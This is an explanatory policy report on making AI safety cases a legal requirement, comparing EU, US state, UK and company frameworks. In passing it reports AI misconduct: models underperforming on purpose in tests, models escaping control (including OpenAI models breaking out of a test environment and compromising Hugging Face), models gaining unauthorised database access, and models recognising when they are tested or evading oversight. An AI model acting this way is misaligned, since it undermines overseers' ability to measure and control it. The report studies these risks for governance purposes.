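# Safety cases as a regulatory requirement for AI: benefits and costs

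## What a safety case is and how a regulator could use one

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for use in a stated setting. Companies write them for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and petrochemical works, and in several of these industries a company cannot get a licence to build or operate until a regulator approves its safety case. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Other industries followed after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, companies had mostly demonstrated a plant's safety by showing that it followed the design rules. The accidents led people to suspect that a company could follow every rule without working out how its own plant might fail, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett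 and colleagues, 2024).

Since 2024 researchers, governments and companies have taken up the idea for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI thinks it should complete certain documents before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). In September 2026 its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" for those documents. Unlike OpenAI's policy for itself, a safety case requirement is a legal duty on a developer to submit a safety case to a regulator or an approved reviewer.

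### The four parts

The acceptance criterion defines "safe enough". It can be a number, such as the yearly probability of a disaster of a given size, or a comparison, as when a maker of self-driving cars tries to show that its car is at least as safe as a human driver. Some industries set two thresholds. Risk above the upper threshold is unacceptable, risk below the lower one requires no further action, and for risk in between, the company must take every reasonable measure to reduce it. A criterion can also be qualitative. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses "no unacceptable cyber risk" because nobody could yet measure such a risk reliably enough to compare it with a number.

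The argument is the chain of claims that leads from the evidence to the criterion. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts the arguments available for AI into four kinds. A developer can argue inability (the model could not cause the harm even with no safeguards), control (the safeguards would prevent the harm), trustworthiness (the model could cause the harm but reliably will not) or deference (other AI systems have checked the model and found it safe). Evidence is whatever supports the claims, such as test results, experiments with human volunteers, expert judgement, mathematical proofs and records of how the company works.

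The scope of a safety case lists the system version, users, safeguards and assumptions for which the argument holds. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, describes the first task in safety assurance as drawing a boundary round the system. If the boundary is too small, the developer leaves out risks for which it is responsible, and if it is too large, the developer has to answer for things it cannot control. The boundary is hard to draw for AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that a model's behaviour varies with the prompt and its risks shift with further training or with the software around it, whereas a reactor has a stable design and known ways of failing.

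All four parts rest on the assumption that the system is treated as unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe.

### A worked example

Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case for an imaginary model but did not claim the sketch would be enough for a real one. Goemans and colleagues worked out one part of such a case, on cyberattack, in much more detail. The example below combines the two.

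The model has a trillion parameters, and anyone with a free online account can use it, but only through the developer's servers. A second AI system monitors activity and flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. The developer has allowed a margin for a year of improvement from better prompting and surrounding software, plus the gains from further training with a tenth of the original computing power. Once the model improves beyond that margin, the developer must write a new safety case.

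The acceptance criterion is that the system must have less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The inability argument is that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause such an event.

That claim is too broad to test, so the developer divides it into narrower ones. It lists ways a model might kill on that scale, such as through cyberattack, through chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or by escaping human control, and claims for each that the model lacks the necessary ability. It then divides cyberattack into scenarios. In one, a person with some technical knowledge but no hacking expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure, and performs as well as a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer tests the easiest scenarios, reasoning that a model that doesn't help with those is unlikely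 to be dangerous in harder ones. Testers cannot attack a real power grid, so they give the model capture-the-flag exercises, in which it must break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text. Each of these steps depends on its own sub-claim.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The list of dangers is complete, and together they stay under the criterion | A risk identification report that outsiders have checked | A danger nobody listed; small risks that add up |
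| The developer chose the right attack scenarios | Outside threat research; advice from national cybersecurity authorities | Attack methods that governments keep secret |
| The exercises resemble real attacks, and the pass mark matches a real attacker's skill | Trials in which people of known skill attempt the same exercises; expert estimates | A developer that picks exercises its model does badly |
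| The model scored below the pass mark | The evaluation report; an independent review | Errors in running or reading the test |
| The testers drew out everything the model can do | Records of the prompts, tools and extra training they tried | Attackers with better training data; a model that underperforms on purpose |

The top row involves adding up the risks from separate dangers. Suppose the developer shows that the yearly probability of each of three dangers is below 4 in 100 million. Each is well under the criterion of 10 in 100 million, but together they can total almost 12 in 100 million, in which case the safety case fails even though every branch looked sound.

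The gap between the bottom of the table and the criterion is wider. A capture-the-flag exercise yields a score, and no accepted calculation turns that score into a probability of 1 in 10 million. Goemans and colleagues warned that tying test results to a numerical threshold would suggest an unattainable level of rigour. In practice, getting from the test results to the number would depend mostly on expert judgement.

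No one can write a test for a kind of attack that nobody has yet seen, which is a further difficulty. Goemans and colleagues respond with monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. Feakins and colleagues object that the template attaches this evidence directly to the claim, without an argument connecting the two. They seem right, because a plan to respond quickly is not evidence that the model is incapable. Goemans and colleagues also concede that harm could happen faster than the response and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model.

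An inability argument fails once a model gains the capability in question. This has already happened in the cyber domain. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model had met its "Critical" threshold. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can discover flaws that nobody knew about in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack through them, and it doesn't need step-by-step human guidance. A developer could not honestly submit the cyber branch above for such a model. It would have to argue control instead, with evidence about its safeguards. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues judged that well-established methods for supporting such arguments did not yet exist.

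Theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, would also void the safety case. The test results would still stand, since theft alone does not make the model more capable, but the stolen copy would fall outside the case's scope. It would not run on the developer's servers, so the developer could neither monitor it nor take it offline. The thief could also train it well past the margin the developer allowed for.

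### Documents that resemble a safety case

Frontier developers already publish a good deal about safety, but most of it is not a safety case. A safety framework is a company-wide policy for assessing and reducing severe risks. Several developers have published one since 2023, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that these frameworks differ in their risk thresholds, how often developers test, and what developers commit to do about the risks. In May, for example, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices line up with Californian and European rules. A developer can build a safety case on its framework, but proving that it followed the framework is not enough. As Buhl and colleagues point out, it must also justify the framework, for instance by explaining why a model below the capability thresholds is safe enough to release.

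A set of test results doesn't include the argument that a safety case requires. For example, a low score on a hacking exercise becomes part of a safety case only when the developer explains why that exercise and its pass mark are relevant to the chance of a disaster.

A risk report gathers the evidence for and against danger but need not conclude that the system is safe. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* proposes a report that covers the catastrophic risk at a whole company, now and in the near future. Companies do not consistently distinguish risk reports from safety cases. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic used the term "risk report" for a document about the danger of a model acting on goals its developer did not intend. The document concluded that the risk was very low, and outside reviewers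 agreed. A legislature that wants a safety case would therefore have to write into the law that the developer must reach and defend a conclusion, rather than rely on the document's title.

### From writing to decision

The developer writes the safety case, a reviewer examines it, and someone with authority then decides whether the training run or the release goes ahead.

Developers should start writing a safety case early. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, hold that a safety case runs from the start of development until the system is retired, and they complain that the AI literature mostly treats it as a justification put together for release. They give the example of aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development rather than because they passed their tests. An early draft can also show a developer, while there is still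 time to act, that it should filter dangerous material out of the training data.

The reviewer may be a team inside the company, an outside auditor or the regulator. They check whether the sub-claims, if true, would establish the top claim. They also check whether the evidence supports the sub-claims and whether the assumptions in the scope are reasonable, which can mean running some of the tests again. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a regulator could also have a third party write the opposing case, since people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is.

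OpenAI's September guidelines contain a version of this. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing) on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that a second member of staff writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the safety case, and the training team must answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the training run. If a later discovery, such as a new security flaw, might invalidate the case, the company must start a plan to pause the affected training runs. Auditors can check the documents, but all the veto holders the article mentions work for OpenAI.

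Under a safety case requirement, the regulator may both review the safety case and decide whether to approve it. The developer's work continues after approval. If the safety case assumes that the model refuses a certain share of harmful requests, the developer has to track the actual share after release. It also revises the safety case at set intervals or after events such as the discovery of a new way around the safeguards.

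### Three legal uses

A law can require developers to submit safety cases for information only, without giving the regulator power to block or punish based on them. California already has a similar reporting duty, though it covers the results of risk assessments and not full safety cases. Large developers send these results to a state office, every three months by default, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*. Under an information-only requirement, the developer bears the cost of keeping records and writing the argument, but a weak argument does not delay its product. The regulator needs a secure place to keep confidential documents and enough skilled staff to learn from them. Buhl and colleagues see this as a possible interim step that lets officials practice reviewing safety cases before they get the power to refuse approval.

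Requiring approval before training or release is far more demanding for both the developer and the regulator. The developer cannot proceed until the regulator is satisfied, so it risks delay or refusal on top of the cost of preparing the safety case. The regulator normally has to set the acceptance criterion. It needs staff who understand both frontier models and risk assessment, the power to demand information, access to the model and an appeals process. Nuclear regulators also comment on early drafts, which adds to the work. Approval before training is difficult for the further reason that there is no finished model to test, so the evidence would have to come from earlier models, forecasts and the safeguards around the training run.

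The third use comes after something has gone wrong, when a regulator, or a court hearing a claim for damages, could use the safety case to judge whether the developer was negligent in releasing the model. The regulator has little to do before any harm occurs. The developer has to write the safety case carefully and keep the dated version and its supporting evidence, knowing that a hostile expert may one day read it. The regulator or court later has the harder job of reconstructing what a careful developer would have concluded from the evidence available at the time. A legislature could adopt more than one of the three uses, for example by requiring approval and keeping liability as well.

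### Claimed benefits and costs

Supporters claim that a safety case requirement:

- forces a developer to spell out its reasoning, so that gaps show
- puts the work of demonstrating safety on the company that knows the system best
- leaves the developer free to choose its methods as the technology changes
- rewards better safeguards and better tests

The costs that critics, and many supporters, name are:

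- the expense of the document and of the risk management behind it, together with legal uncertainty for the developer
- a heavy demand for skilled reviewers, whose judgements may be inconsistent
- more room for regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees
- long, technical and partly secret documents that outsiders cannot easily check
- false confidence, if a poor safety case passes review

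## What laws and companies already require

The frontier AI laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois do not require developers to get a safety case approved before releasing a model. The EU comes closest, because its Model Report contains most of a safety case, but a company can release its model before anyone approves the report. The three states mainly require large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. The rules for self-driving vehicles go further, and in some places a manufacturer must persuade an authority that its system is safe before putting the vehicle on the road.

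### The EU's Model Report

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that make general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission says companies must notify it when they learn that they are developing one of these models, and must assess and reduce the risks.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) spells out one way to do this. Signing is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) points out that companies may show by other means that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among those that signed, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

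A signatory sends its Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time it puts the model on the market. If it is acting in good faith and sends an interim report, it can send the full one up to 15 business days after that deadline. The Model Report describes the model, the tests and the safeguards. It covers at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. It also includes reports from outside evaluators, or an explanation of why there are none.

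The section on the company's reasons for going ahead most resembles a safety case. It must justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, state how much safety margin the company allowed, and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The developer in the worked example could reuse much of its document here, including its margin for later improvements to the model.

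The Code is weaker on the acceptance criterion, because each company writes its own. The company defines tiers of risk, largely by what a model can do, and explains why staying within a given tier keeps the risk acceptable. One developer might accept a model only if it gives a novice no more help with a biological weapon than a search engine would, while another might accept more help and rely on its safeguards. Both would have to defend their choice, but the Code sets no figure that they must meet.

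Signatories must also keep the Model Report current. A company must revise the report if it has reason to think its justification no longer holds. For its most capable models, it normally sends an update at least every six months.

For the first year, the AI Office had no formal powers to enforce these requirements. It received information from companies and held what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with them. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls. The Act also allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make models they put on the market before August 2025 comply. Lawfare ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. They are only four months old, so there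 is little evidence yet of how the AI Office will use them.

All of these powers can be used after release, so if a company writes a poor justification, its model can be in use for weeks or months before the AI Office objects. A full safety case requirement would add an acceptance criterion set by officials and, in its strictest form, a decision by the AI Office before the model goes on sale. It would also bind companies that never signed the Code. The Code may matter outside Europe even without those additions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the Code's safety chapter may indicate the norms that will shape expectations of frontier developers worldwide.

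### California, New York and Illinois

California's first attempt, SB 1047, went further than the law the state eventually enacted, SB 53. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required yearly outside audits. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and called for rules that drew on empirical analysis of what AI systems can do. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes SB 53 as a pared-down successor. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it was the first of the few state bills on catastrophic risks from AI to become law.

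SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a cutoff meant to spare small firms.

A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it assesses catastrophic risks, what thresholds it uses and how it decides whether its safeguards are adequate. When it releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an old one, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including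 when a company breaks its own framework.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It does not set a maximum probability for such an incident, so the definition can't serve as an acceptance criterion. The law also doesn't require developers to argue that a particular release is safe enough. A developer could publish its test scores, describe its safeguards and comply in full without explaining why the remaining risk is tolerable.

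*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains that the law is meant partly to produce evidence for later policy. Companies hold most of the expertise, so they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims. If officials impose detailed rules too early, they may lock in methods that don't work, but if they wait, they may expose the public to serious harm.

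In the year after SB 53 passed, models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Ziosi and colleagues expect such incidents to become more frequent. Yet they write that California, at the start of implementation, still faces basic choices about which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They also think the state must improve its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The "verify" half of the policy is therefore less developed than the "trust" half. Several people behind the report have since moved to organisations with a stake in these decisions: one writer now works for the California office that receives the incident reports, another works for Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined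 OpenAI.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The version legislators passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have done. The final version drops that ban and relies on disclosure, as SB 53 does.

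Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Such an audit would come close to the review of a safety case only if the auditor had to judge the framework itself, as well as whether the company followed it.

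Supporters of stronger rules think the disclosure laws fall short. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that "mere transparency is insufficient" when several companies have said that their own models may help people build biological weapons and have caught users carrying out cyberattacks with them. The group campaigns for regulation, but its evidence comes from the companies' own disclosures. Its argument is hard to dismiss because a disclosure law can require a developer to announce a danger without requiring it to show that it has dealt with it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* is more hopeful and presents disclosure as the foundation for later policy. The two views are compatible if legislators use what they learn from the disclosures.

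The federal government requires less. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were going through a voluntary government review process whose details were unpublished.

### Self-driving vehicles

EU Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. The manufacturer must show a national approval authority that its driving system is free of unreasonable risk in the conditions it was designed for. The authority examines the manufacturer's analysis and safety management, and has the vehicle tested. If the authority isn't satisfied, the manufacturer can't sell that type of vehicle.

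The regulation also suggests an acceptance criterion of one death per 10 million hours of operation. The manufacturer can use a different measure if it shows that the result is at least as sound. The manufacturer could not show that it meets such a criterion by test driving alone. A hundred vehicles running day and night would take more than 11 years to cover 10 million hours, and they would have to run for about 34 years without a single death to give 95% confidence that the true rate was below the limit. The manufacturer therefore has to combine road tests with simulations and an analysis of what could go wrong, and explain why together they support the figure, as the argument in a safety case would.

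Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles designed to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised vehicle must have a company that is responsible for how it drives, and that company commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading safety information. The government plans to have the whole system running in the second half of 2027. Companies running trials should already prepare a safety case and publish a shortened version under an official code of practice, which is not itself law.

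Recent rules and proposals for automated vehicles also use the term "safety case". In January 2026, a United Nations working party on automated vehicles approved a global regulation under which manufacturers would submit a safety case, have their safety management audited and monitor their vehicles in use. California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed in April 2025 to require a safety case in applications for permits to run driverless cars, but the state requires nothing comparable from companies that release frontier models.

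This is partly because driving is easier to assess. A self-driving taxi does one job, often in one city. Governments have decades of crash statistics to compare it with, and they already had offices that approve vehicles. A general-purpose model has no human equivalent whose accident rate could serve as a benchmark, and its developer can't list everything people will do with it. Legislators could therefore copy the procedure from driving, in which a company submits an argument and an authority decides, but they would need a different criterion for accepting the argument.

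The table sets the main duties against the parts of a safety case.

| Duty | Acceptance criterion | Argument that risk is acceptable | Evidence | Scope | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Model Report | Company's own | Required | Tests, safeguards, outside evaluations | One model, with conditions that end the justification | No |
| California SB 53 | Company's own thresholds | Not required | Summaries of risk assessments | Each new or substantially changed frontier model | No |
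| New York RAISE Act | Company's own thresholds | Not required | Published framework, incident reports | Frontier models of large developers | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Company's own thresholds | Not required | As in New York, plus yearly audits from 2028 | Frontier models of large developers | No |
| EU regulation on automated vehicles | Official, with a suggested figure | Required | Road tests, simulation, safety management | One vehicle type in stated driving conditions | Yes |

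To require full safety cases, the American states would have to add both the argument and the criterion. Companies probably have much of the evidence already, since they need it for their risk assessments, but they would have to connect it to a conclusion and let an official or an approved reviewer judge whether the conclusion follows.

### The proposal in the British Parliament

Britain has no law specifically on the safety of frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute tests models before release only because developers agree to it. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) notes that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee the institute access to a new model, and no one is required to act when it and the developer disagree about whether a model is safe.

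The committee identified ten gaps in the British system and recommended ways to close each. The fifth gap is the "absence of safety-proof evidence before release". Several of the others concern what a regulator would need to use such evidence. Britain has not defined which harms and what level of risk are acceptable, so there is no acceptance criterion. No law gives officials access to models or provides for independent checks on companies' claims, and no one has the power to halt a release. If Parliament closed only the fifth gap, officials would receive documents they could neither check properly nor act on. Closing the others too would give Britain most of what a safety case requirement needs.

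The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, whereas the EU Code and the American laws let the company decide first. The committee also lists a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm as one of five approaches that it thinks may be needed together.

The committee observes that most leading developers are American or Chinese and outside British jurisdiction, which would complicate any British requirement. A regulator in London would have more influence over what they sell in Britain than over how they train their models. Irreversible releases would also complicate a requirement, and the committee wants stronger safeguards for them. When a company publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, it loses control of the copies just as it would after a theft, so a recall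 order would come too late.

The committee's recommendations do not bind the government. On November 30 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, gave MPs four principles for AI: human control, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) and welcomed the principles as echoing the committee's report. The principles would let independent experts check, possibly from inside the company, whether a developer is managing its risks effectively. They would not require developers to present a safety case before release. Burnham described them as the start of a conversation about global guardrails ahead of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

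### What the companies have promised

Some developers have promised more than the law requires. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to requiring safety cases. It sets critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without precautions. Once a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model to the public. For the levels that concern AI research itself, the review also covers large-scale use inside the company. The company's own governance bodies decide whether the case is good enough.

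Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, commits the company to publish a risk report every three to six months and to obtain outside review in certain circumstances. Anthropic now discloses more of its reasoning as a result, but the same revision dropped its earlier promise not to go ahead until its safeguards were ready, whatever its competitors did.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets requirements for two levels of capability. If a model reaches the "High" level, OpenAI will not deploy it until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, which the company's Astra model reached in cybersecurity, safeguards are also required during development. An internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the leaders.

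After OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July and compromised parts of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced automated monitoring of training runs and evaluations. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the system is designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they must pause the run. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

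Outsiders can enforce only some of these promises. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes under that law, and Brookings sees the law's central purpose as turning years of voluntary commitments into something the state can monitor and enforce. But a company can put its legal commitments and its wider ambitions in separate documents, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies the relevant parts of its approach to specific regulatory obligations, while its Preparedness Framework also includes practices that OpenAI says "go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

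The legal document can also cover less. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models that the company has released. It applies to internally used models only in some cases, where the danger is that the model will evade human oversight. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a group that evaluates AI models, shows what a developer might write if it worked from the legal texts. It draws mainly on the EU Code, with SB 53 as a secondary source, so it includes a section on Model Reports that SB 53 alone would not require.

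Regulators have some power over a company that ignores a purely voluntary policy. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it, so California could act against a developer that claimed to run safety reviews and did not. In Europe, the AI Office can ask a signatory whether it is following the framework it adopted under the Code. Neither California nor the EU prevents a company from lowering its own standard. Under SB 53, a developer that weakens its framework has to publish the new version, with its reasons, within 30 days of the change.

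## Who has to prove what

A developer in California may release a model unless somebody finds a legal reason to stop it. If the law required an approved safety case first, the developer could not release the model without approval. The burden of proof is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever carries it loses when the evidence is inconclusive. An unclear result therefore lets the release go ahead if the government carries the burden, but if the developer carries it, the model stays off the market until the developer finds better evidence or seeks approval for a more limited release.

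### What the developer knows

The developer is usually in the best position to find out whether its model is dangerous. It has the training data, the earlier versions and the people who built them, and it can start another test the same day. A regulator would have to ask for access first, and perhaps go to court for the records.

The burden of proof also affects which evidence a developer looks for. Suppose it could test whether volunteers with no training in biology can plan the production of a pathogen with the model's help. If the government has to prove danger, the developer has little to gain from the test, because a reassuring result changes nothing and an alarming one helps the government. If the developer has to prove safety, skipping the test leaves its safety case without evidence it needs. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's proposal for risk reports, raises this argument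 against his own view, noting that companies can hide unfavorable evidence or avoid looking for it.

But developers lack some of the information a safety case needs. Intelligence agencies know more about which groups are trying to build weapons, so officials would have to share some of that knowledge for a safety case to be any good. Developers also understand their own models imperfectly. *OpenAI proposes “common limits” for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a proposal in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects the main methods of auditing models to become less reliable and models to get better at recognizing when they are being tested. If he is right, some of the missing information isn't available to anyone. The argument for putting the burden on the developer then depends on how much harm a mistake could do.

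### The size of the possible harm

Suppose a model brings a benefit B if it is safe and causes a harm H if it is not, and that refusing it brings neither. If p is the probability that the model is unsafe, approval has an expected value of (1 − p)B − pH, which is positive only when p is below B/(B + H). For a benefit of $1 billion and a harm of $100 billion, the cut-off is 1/101, or about 1%.

Evidence usually leaves a range of values for p rather than a single one. The burden of proof matters only if the cut-off falls within that range.

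| Values of p that fit the evidence | Developer must show p is below 1% | Government must show p is above 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.5% | Approved | Approved |
| 0.3% to 4% | Refused | Approved |
| 2% to 10% | Refused | Refused |

Refusing a safe model forfeits $1 billion, and approving an unsafe one costs $100 billion. In the middle row, nobody knows whether refusal or approval would be the mistake, but a mistaken refusal would cost less. If the true probability that the model is unsafe is 0.3%, refusing it forfeits about $700 million on average. If the probability is 4%, approving it loses about $3 billion on average.

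If the evidence fits a risk anywhere from 0.3% to 1.5%, a regulator that gave equal weight to the two ends would estimate 0.9% and approve, for an average gain of about $90 million. A strict burden of proof on the developer would still lead to refusal. Legislators could accept that loss for the sake of caution, or they could let the regulator decide on its best estimate and apply the burden only when it has no good way to estimate the risk.

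The cut-off falls as the possible harm grows. If the worst outcome costs $1 billion, the same as the benefit, the cut-off is 50%, and it makes sense to let companies sell the product until someone shows it is dangerous. Most software is sold on roughly those terms. If the worst outcome costs $10 trillion, the cut-off is about 0.01%. Showing that a risk is below a lower cut-off also takes more evidence. If a release could be repeated as a trial, about 300 trials without harm would give 95% confidence that the risk per trial was below 1%, but the same confidence that it was below 0.01% would take about 30,000. So the larger the possible harm, the more often the evidence will be inconclusive and the decision will depend on who has the burden of proof.

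A developer left to itself would also choose too high a cut-off, because it doesn't pay for all the harm. If it collects the whole $1 billion but would go bankrupt after paying $10 billion in damages, its cut-off is a 1/11 chance of disaster, or about 9%. It would then expect to profit from releasing a model with a 5% chance of disaster, even though the release would be a terrible bet for everyone else.

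The calculation treats refusal as final, but a developer can usually come back a few months later with better evidence, so a wrong refusal often only delays the release. It also assumes that refusal prevents the harm. If a rival would release an equally dangerous model anyway, refusing this one prevents less than $100 billion of harm, and the cut-off should be higher.

### Two proposals from autumn 2026

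In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would put the burden of proof on the government. The Commerce Department could block a model only by going to a federal court with detailed arguments of its own, separate from anything an independent evaluator had found (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

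The grounds for blocking are narrow. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and must meet the casualty and damage thresholds in California's SB 53. It must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The word "imminent" probably matters more than the thresholds. In the example above, a model with a 2% chance of causing $100 billion in harm has an expected net loss of about $1 billion, but a government lawyer would struggle to persuade a judge that a 2% risk is imminent.

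The department would get some help from independent evaluators, who would check the models and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. But the evaluators could certify themselves, and the developer could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects auditors to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. If he is right, the government would have to meet its burden of proof with poor evidence.

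The draft does not fit well with what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes him as wanting releases blocked or reversed if models "do not meet high standards of safety". Under that rule, a model could be stopped just for failing to meet the standard, whereas the draft would require the government to prove the danger itself.

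Anthropic has since backed away from parts of the text. Its head of federal affairs said that the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised a revision. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, Amodei said in December that staff had written the document after requests from congressional offices, that they had gone beyond their task, and that he had not read it. He added that the company's position on regulation had not changed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in late November, Amodei (2026) asks for a law that includes risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators who work inside the companies with much the same access as employees. Such evaluators would narrow the gap between what a developer knows and what a government can prove. Amodei also opposes any weakening of liability.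 In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that complying with the new rules should not protect a company from being sued.

A serious argument for making the government go to court to block a model is that an official who can block it by remaining unconvinced can use that power against a company the administration dislikes. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* mentions that Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court in June, so the company has reason to worry. But a legislature can guard against abuse without moving the burden of proof, by requiring the regulator to give written reasons by a deadline and letting the developer appeal to a court that decides whether the refusal was reasonable.

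OpenAI's proposal puts the burden of proof on developers. On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but going past each capability threshold should "require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place" (quoted in Downes, 2026). A developer with inconclusive evidence would therefore have to stay below the threshold. This would restrict the development of more capable models, whereas Anthropic's draft concerns the release and use of finished ones.

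Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen to one that didn't. These are large gaps, because a burden of proof needs a decision-maker. If each company decides for itself whether its safeguards are sufficient, it only has to convince itself. Downes reads the post as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since the post says the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but nothing in it would yet stop a training run.

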